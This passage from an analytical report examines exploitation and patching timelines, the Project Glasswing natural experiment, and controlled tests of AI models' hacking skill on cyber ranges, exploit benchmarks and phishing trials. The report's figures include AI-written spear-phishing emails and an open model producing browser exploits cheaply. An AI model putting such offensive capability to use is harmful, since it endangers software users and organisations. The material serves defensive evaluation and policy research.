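A surge of new flaws could produce this result even if attackers behaved the same way, because quick attacks on those flaws appear in the data immediately and slow ones appear only years later. VulnCheck counted 45% more CVE records in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws.

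### How long repairs take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw after detecting it, up from 32, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% the year before.

Comparing medians gives contradictory answers about who is ahead. Verizon's 43 days to patch puts attackers 50 days ahead when compared with Mandiant's −7 days to exploitation, but defenders 37 days ahead when compared with VulnCheck's 80 days. Neither result means much, because the figures cover different flaws and start from different dates. xm4ch1ne makes a similar comparison and dates the attackers' lead to about 2020, but uses repair times for severe flaws in web applications, while Mandiant's figures cover flaws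 that attackers used.

Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's patching data, reports a much shorter median time of nine days from detection to repair in both years. It counts each flaw on each machine separately. If a company patches 90 of its 100 machines within nine days and the last one on day 43, the median machine is patched within nine days, but the company takes 43 days to finish.

The nine-day figure also includes only flaws that were eventually fixed, which is another case of truncation and here makes defenders look fast. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* warns that dropping unpatched flaws biases every estimate. A survival curve instead tracks all flaws, fixed or not, and shows the share still open after each week. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected cases in Qualys' latest data were still open, up from 27% the year before. After a year, 9% were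 open, up from 5%. The median for fixed flaws stayed at nine days, but a rough interpolation suggests that defenders needed about 18 days to fix half of all cases, up from 13 the year before.

Defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that more than 500 firms took 159 days to fix half of their known flaws, most of which nobody was attacking. These data are older than the data on the most dangerous flaws and come from different firms, so the gap in repair times is only a rough indication.

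Qualys also compared patching and exploitation times flaw by flaw, which is better than comparing medians from separate sources. For 88% of 52 prominent flaws, the average organization patched more slowly than attackers exploited the flaw. But attackers had exploited 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, so defenders could not have patched those first. Of the other 23, attackers were faster on about 17. Qualys chose flaws with complete attack timelines and acknowledges that these may be the high-profile ones. Its average repair times are also much longer than typical ones. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular programming framework, the average was 5.4 times the median.

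All these comparisons use the first known attack anywhere in the world, which may have hit a single target. Suppose a spy agency uses a flaw against one embassy on the day of disclosure, and criminals start searching for unpatched hospitals on day 30. By Qualys's measure, a hospital that patches on day 20 was slower than the attackers, but the criminals can't use the flaw against it. To measure how often defenders patch in time, researchers would need to know how many organizations were still unpatched when attackers reached them.

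### Is repair the bottleneck?

Verizon attributes slower patching to the growing number of flaws, including those in CISA's catalog. The median organization faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relays Verizon's suggestion that the data may show a "speed of light" for repairs, a limit on what people can do when they must review, schedule and approve each patch. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated patching and presents it as the way past that limit.

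Qualys' own figures don't show a fixed limit on how many cases organizations can close. The share of cases still open after four weeks fell from 45% to 27% over the first three years, then rose to 35% in the fourth. Organizations closed 68% more cases in the fourth year than in the third, but they fell behind because the total number of cases grew by 78%. Much of that growth may reflect Qualys monitoring more machines, rather than each machine having more flaws.

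Before an organization can install a patch, someone has to write one. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI makes suspected flaws cheap to find but leaves people to confirm, repair and release fixes for them. They divide the cost of each accepted fix as follows:

cost per fix = (finding + validation + repair + review) / number of real flaws

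Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports, of which 200 describe real flaws. Finding them costs $50,000, checking all 1,000 costs $100,000, and repairing and reviewing the real ones costs $200,000, for a total of $1,750 per fix. If better AI cuts the cost of finding flaws to $1,000, each fix still costs $1,505, only 14% less. The project also needs as many hours of expert work as before, or ten times as many hours if cheaper searching produces ten times as many reports.

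Well-funded software projects can handle a surge in reported flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found 271 for a single version of the browser. Volunteer projects have fewer people to review reports. The Center for Internet Security says that the backlog of reports forced the software project cURL and the Internet Bug Bounty to shut down their programs, which rewarded people for reporting flaws.

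The argument that repair is the bottleneck is strongest for software makers, who have to check each new report. Organizations that install patches can ignore most flaws, because attackers use few of them. VulnCheck counted newly exploited flaws equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023. An organization that can tell which flaws attackers will use needs far less capacity than one that tries to patch everything. But CISA now recommends patching some of the most dangerous flaws within three days, and in Qualys' data 68% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw.

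### Can AI explain the speed-up?

Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* attributes the Clock's falling numbers to AI, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Clock's median dropped from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 days for flaws from 2021, though this drop is also the part most affected by missing dates from before CISA's catalog. The later fall, from 68 days to zero, coincides with the spread of generative AI, but it is the part most affected by truncation.

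One part of the speed-up remains after correction. According to the Clock, the number of flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication rose from about 50 for 2018 to about 300 for 2024, then fell to about 260 for 2025. Truncation can't create extra cases, but better detection can, as can a change in which flaws get CVE numbers. VulnCheck links much of the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Jericho also doubts the Clock's zero-day count, which was 320 for 2024 in an earlier version, when VulnDB listed 89.

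If AI were speeding up attackers, the effect might appear first in the weeks after a flaw is published, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw is and AI can help them write code to exploit it. In VulnCheck's data, the rate at which flaws were first exploited in this period nearly doubled. Attackers first exploited 80 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026.

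The increase may have other causes. There were many more new flaws to attack. Attackers also exploited 116 flaws by the day of publication in the first half of 2026, a slightly lower rate than the 256 in all of 2025, so some flaws may have moved from that group to the group exploited after publication. Recording an attack one day late would be enough to move a flaw. Attackers had used only 1.3% of the flaws that AI helped find, about the same as the overall rate. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June 2026, so they show little of what attackers could do with the stronger models that companies released that summer and fall.

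## Did giving defenders a stronger AI first reduce exploitation?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any the public could use. The program, Project Glasswing, allowed them to use it only for defense. They then published far more flaws in their own products, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not detectably fall in the first months.

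Comparing one year with the next can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Glasswing allows a better comparison because some firms got a stronger model on a known date and others could not have it. Economists call this a natural experiment because events, not random assignment, divided the firms into groups that researchers can compare.

Anthropic explains in its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it held the model back because no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organizations were due to get access from June.

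### Comparing changes

Suppose a US firm with the model published 100 flaws in the six months before the launch and 240 in the six months after. The model may not have caused the whole increase, because public AI tools were improving too. Suppose also that a firm without the model went from 50 flaws to 60 over the same period, a rise of 20%. If the US firm's output would also have risen by 20% without the model, it would have published 120 flaws instead of 240, so the model doubled its output.

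This method is called difference-in-differences because it measures how much more one group changed than the other. It works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model, an assumption known as parallel trends. If the US firm would have pulled ahead anyway, the method wrongly counts that lead as an effect of the model.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, applied the method to Glasswing. The data cover all 176,384 flaws that received a CVE record between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. A second comparison group has 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not launch partners. Adding Russian firms, which published only 10 flaws in that year, did not change the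 result.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that used to publish 29. That estimate gives every firm equal weight, and disclosures grew much faster at the largest firms. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671. The Glasswing firms' combined disclosures roughly quadrupled while the Chinese firms' rose by 23%, a relative increase of a little more than threefold.

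The increase was only about 40% relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic expanded the program, and the gap with the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 may already have had the model. Anthropic gave access at launch to more than 40 organizations it didn't name, and according to its May report, Cloudflare, one of the 26, found 2,000 bugs with the model. Including such firms in the comparison group makes the effect look smaller than it was.

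The comparison is unreliable after May. Oracle, another of the 26, fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). It may have joined the program in June or used other tools.

The increase included high-impact flaws, which let an attacker do more damage than the typical flaw. Disclosures of these rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms. The increase did not come from clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing a backlog would have lengthened that time.

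Mythos may not have caused all of the increase, though. The firms' own security teams found eight times as many flaws as before, but that accounts for only about a third of the rise. Outsiders credited with finding flaws account for about two fifths, and the remaining flaws have no named finder. Part of the increase began in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which the Glasswing firms could use and the Chinese firms couldn't. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from that month, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120% to 63%. That split is uncertain because many partners were already using Mythos in March.

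### Where the outside researchers went

Software companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A company that finds more of its own flaws leaves fewer for outsiders to report. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The chance that a researcher was active in a given month didn't change.

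If those researchers moved because of Mythos, the program also helped firms that never had the model. But the decline is small, about one flaw every two years for researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, and part of it may come from a drift that had already begun in 2025.

Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers who had not been credited with finding any flaws in 2024.

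### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or two thirds. This doesn't show that attackers became less able to exploit these products, because the number of flaws they exploited did not change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

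The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because firms published more flaws. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then get a better search tool and publish 2,500, and attackers again exploit 14. This dilution effect lowers the share to 0.56%, a drop of 0.84 percentage points. A customer who uses all this software still faces 14 exploited flaws and has 1,500 more patches to install.

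Dilution could explain the whole decline. If the number of exploited flaws stays constant while the total number of flaws grows a little less than threefold, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. The Glasswing firms' total number of flaws grew about threefold relative to the Chinese firms'.

VulnCheck's list of flaws credited to Anthropic shows the same effect. In late September, attackers had exploited 2 of the 300 flaws on it, or 0.67%, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 9 the list had 442 flaws and the exploited share was 0.45%. The share fell by a third in about six weeks, but the number of exploited flaws was still two.

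The "did not change" result is uncertain because exploitation is rare. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms (the Chinese firms had too few cases for this estimate), the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third. But a rough calculation from the study's margins of error gives a range from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, so the data can't rule out a large benefit or a moderate increase in attacks. Because the treated group had only 13 firms, Mosk also calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

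The result does count against the fear that many more disclosures would lead to many more attacks. Mosk found no sign that attackers used the extra flaws within three months, even though the flaws looked useful to them. A public forecasting system, which estimates the chance that attackers will use each flaw in the next 30 days, rated the extra flaws as highly as earlier ones. The number with public exploit code, a working demonstration of an attack, rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 firms.

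### Fewer zero-days, or only a smaller share?

Most of the fall in the exploited share of disclosures came from zero-days, which faster patching can't prevent. The probability that a Glasswing firm's flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the 26 others.

It also suggests that attackers had not yet found the extra flaws. Defenders have to find such flaws to get ahead, but finding them doesn't prove that they prevented any attacks. People often learn of a zero-day because somebody caught an attacker using it, whereas an AI model finds flaws by searching code, without any attack. Adding thousands of flaws found by AI therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

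A fall in the number of zero-days would be needed to show that defenders found flaws before attackers did. The Glasswing firms had about four zero-days a month, and Mosk found no significant change. A drop to three a month would mean 18 in six months instead of 24, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

Any real drop would also probably come after Mosk's data end. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Glasswing began. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in May that a spy agency would otherwise have discovered in December, the benefit is one fewer zero-day in December.

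### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also examined whether attackers are more likely to exploit a flaw if AI helped find it. It combined its Anthropic list with one from a research initiative at Berkeley, totaling 1,061 flaws. By the end of June 2026, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck compares this with 1.4% for all flaws and concludes that those found with AI are not inherently more attractive to attackers.

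The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4% counts every flaw newly found to be exploited in the half-year, including 148 that were more than a year old. Without those, the rate is at most about 1%, which makes the AI-found flaws look slightly more likely to be exploited than the rest. But fourteen cases are too few to establish that, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

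Attackers also had little time to exploit many of these flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that none of the main AI bug-hunting programs ran for the full half-year. Glasswing started in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak appeared in May. Mosk avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same number of days.

VulnCheck's count and Mosk's study both found that attackers had not rushed to exploit the new discoveries, but they cover different sets of flaws. Mosk counted every flaw in 13 organizations' products, whoever found it. VulnCheck counted flaws in anyone's products that somebody had publicly attributed to AI, so it missed any that a firm found with Mythos and published without saying so.

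### Two pictures of repair

The sources also seem to disagree about whether defenders can repair so many flaws. Mosk looked at flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. Relative to other companies, the Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Debian, Ubuntu and other Linux distributors also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

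Anthropic's record of its own searches looks much worse. Besides giving Mythos to partners, the company used it and other Claude models to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It tracks the results on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

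| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By late July, VulnCheck could trace only 126 published CVE records to the first 23,019 findings. In November, it reported that 217 of 37,966 findings (0.6%) had been fixed, while Anthropic counted 629. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI website KIberblick, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic also counts fixes that maintainers released without replying to its report.

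The choice of denominator matters even more. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so 12% is a better measure of how they are coping than 0.6%. The lower figure is low mainly because there are too few people to check the findings. Security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings by November.

Still, 12% is low. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period has since ended for flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

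Some of the reports needed no patch because they were wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for every finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the lead developer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to those that the security firms reviewed, and it counts as real both duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

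Verifying flaws before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search, verifies each flaw, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But that figure comes from the project itself, and maintainers can handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,000.

Both accounts of repair can be accurate, because large companies can handle more reports than volunteers can, and Anthropic's public list leaves out the companies' repairs of their own code. The same difference appears among the launch partners. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, published about 9 flaws a month before the launch and about 10 a month from June to September, while Microsoft's monthly number rose sixfold.

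But Mosk's measures also make the companies look better than they are, because they include only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. The same omission made Qualys' repair times look short. There may be a large backlog of flaws that haven't been fixed or disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 organizations. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic later put the partners' total at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. The 13 organizations published only about 9,000 flaws from April to September, including those that others found.

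Some unpublished flaws have already been fixed. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but published only about one flaw a month from June to September, probably because it fixes its own servers and has no patch for customers to install. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other unpublished flaws remain open. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

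### What else could explain the results?

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers, whose disclosures might have grown faster than those of Chinese firms even without Mythos. Mosk tested for this and found that the two groups' disclosures did not diverge significantly in the months before the firms got access. Mosk also found no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier. Allowing for a separate long-term growth rate among the Glasswing firms reduced the estimated increase only from about 120% to 99%, and dropping any single firm made little difference.

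These tests detect gradual divergence well, but they can't separate the effect of Mythos from that of another tool that arrived the same spring, such as Microsoft's MDASH. Microsoft credited AI for the record 622 fixes in its July update, but that doesn't establish which AI was responsible.

The Chinese firms are also an odd match for Microsoft and Google. Five of them account for about two thirds of the group's flaws, and the top two, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. The method assumes that without Mythos, disclosures at Microsoft and Google would have grown at the same rate as at the Chinese firms.

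Chinese law also complicates the comparison, because it requires companies to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. If officials had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the Glasswing firms would have seemed to pull ahead. But Mosk found that Chinese companies themselves published 62 flaws per month after the launch, up from 46, and that the share published through independent organizations barely changed. The data can't show whether officials kept some flaws out of every public database.

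The exploitation results depend on attacks being detected. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to evidence of an attack was zero days for the Glasswing firms' products and 175 days for Chinese products, so a one-month window misses most of the attacks on Chinese products. Some of the people who detect attacks also work for the Glasswing firms. The results were similar when based only on the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, which depends less on any one company.

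Even a correct count of early attacks misses later ones. For Glasswing firms' flaws published before the launch, about three quarters of the known exploitation appeared within three months. But attackers had not found the extra flaws, so they may need longer to work out how to use them. A published fix also protects only customers who install it, and Mosk could not observe installation. Organizations in Qualys' data were already falling behind on repairs, and customers of the Glasswing firms now have many more patches to install.

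The results also depend on attackers not having the same model. Mosk cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models performed on hacking tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, attackers could have obtained a model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, around the time Mosk's data end. They could then have searched for the same flaws, including those that defenders had found but not fixed. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 4,458 still had no known patch on November 2, although some of those reports were mistaken.

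## What do attack success rates in controlled tests show?

In a laboratory, researchers launch every attack themselves, so they can directly measure the share of attempts that succeed, called the attack success rate. The best AI models now take over a small simulated company network in six or seven of ten attempts, but that network has no defenders and the model starts with access to it.

The attack success rate in a controlled test depends on the target, the attacker's budget, the number of tries, and whether anyone is defending. These conditions can matter as much as the attacker's skill.

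### Tries, defenders and cost

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000.

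Real attack attempts often aren't independent. If one company in a thousand has left a certain flaw open, the success rate across companies is 0.1%, but an attacker who tries the same patched company 1,000 times will fail every time. The attacker would have to try 1,000 different companies to have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attacks that are easy to repeat are therefore more dangerous to companies as a group than to a well-protected one.

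Attackers also succeed less often when defenders notice failed attempts. Suppose each failed try carries a 1% risk that a security team spots the attacker and ends the attack for good. Getting caught is then about ten times as likely on any try as succeeding, so the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 9%, however many tries it makes. Without that risk, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed.

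Because a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can afford many tries, cost per success is a better measure:

cost per success = cost per try / success rate

An AI model that costs $10 per try and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. A model that costs $90 per try but succeeds 60% of the time costs less per success, at $150. Cost per success also reflects the offense-defense balance more closely than the success rate does.

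### Hacking exercises and simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

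These exercises test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a path of weaknesses built in. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and 32 steps from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI gave later scores in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

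| Model | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps completed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before. Together, the two results make a real improvement more likely.

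Success rates also depend on the token budget, which limits how many fragments of words a model can read and write. To compare models over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per exercise and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of exercise, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

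These exercises are now too easy for the newest models. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the token limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do, but without it the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

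The simulated networks can also overstate what models can do, because they lack active defenders and security software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company network with real-time antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The difference of one success is too small to rank the models, but the results show that basic protection doesn't reliably stop either. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

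Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives a cost of about $42 but describes it in one place as the cost of a run and in another as the cost of a successful run. If every run cost $42 and three in ten succeeded, the cost per success was $140.

The software around a model can also change its results. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested several models against a defended network without any supporting software, and scored them using the network's logs rather than the models' own claims. Only Claude Mythos gained full control. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking no longer held once inexpensive software was added. Attackers can add such software too, so a ranking of models tested without it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

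### What counts as success

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how well models write exploit code for 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Models receive a description of each flaw, so the test doesn't measure whether they can find flaws themselves. They earn partial credit for each step toward the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses.

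According to the figures that Mosk cites, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 24%. Kimi K3's score was more than half of Mythos Preview's, but Kimi K3 never achieved full control, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on 20 of them on average, a success rate of 49%.

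Newer open models score higher. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai produced that ranking and chose the models it compared.

The research organization Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A combined index is less sensitive to the quirks of any single test, but its tests define success in different ways.

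Some tests allow one try per task. A test by Anthropic on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, allows eight, and OpenAI's simulated networks allow sixteen. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent try would score 10% with one try, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

A success rate can also understate a model's ability if some of the tasks are impossible. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws but estimates that only 60–70% of them allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, so Epoch AI treats about 584 as the maximum. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33% on the full list but 50% of that maximum.

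Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws, because the available tests are too easy to show differences between the best models. The surge in discoveries by companies in Project Glasswing may be partly due to the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

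### How soon attackers get these abilities

Anthropic could restrict who used Mythos Preview, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on the same tests. It indicates how soon a capability reaches attackers who can't use restricted models.

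How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on hacking exercises, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it matched only a model from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. In AISI's tests of models from most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October 2026, based on Epoch AI's combined index and GLM-5.3.

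Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on AISI's new ranges, so anyone could download a model that performed as well on them about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concludes that this lag has broadly held while the abilities available to everyone have grown.

These results also suggest how long the head start from Project Glasswing lasted. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 to be modestly better than Mythos Preview, which the project's partners received in April. If the results on three ranges carry over to other kinds of hacking, an openly available model had caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months after the project's launch. Mosk's data end in October, before the open model's weights were public.

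Safeguards make the difference between open and closed models larger than test scores suggest. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, an option ordinary users don't have. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused nothing. AISI also says its methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

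Open-weight models can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. On exercises that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, which are also their costs per success. This comparison doesn't extend to tasks that the cheaper model can't solve however many times it tries.

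In a controlled test reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits used flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If an attacker used one such exploit successfully on 10,000 of them, developing it would have cost 10 cents per victim. Users can't protect themselves by installing updates promptly in this case, because the updates haven't reached them yet.

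### Trials on people

Many attacks begin by tricking a person. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful links, and researchers measure its success by the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

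The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a sizable difference between the AI and the experts. How much AI helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker did before. A criminal who used to send generic emails would see the click rate rise more than fourfold, while an expert would gain no clicks but would save labor. The models in the trial are now more than two years old, so its results are a poor estimate of what current models can do.

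Training employees to recognize phishing achieved little in a much larger experiment. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organization to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. On average, the click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. The wording of the email mattered far more, with about 2% of recipients clicking on a supposed password update and 31% on a supposed change to the vacation policy.

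More than half of the employees had clicked at least once by the end. A constant click rate of 7% per email would produce that result over ten emails, because 1 − 0.93^10 is about 52%. Repetition also reduces the benefit of training. If an attacker emails 20 employees with a click rate of 7%, at least one will click 77% of the time. Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 points cuts that only to 66%. Even after a click, other protections may still stop the attacker from getting in.

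### Why defense is harder to score

Only one of the tests that Epoch AI combined, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defense. In it, models read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them in a system's records.

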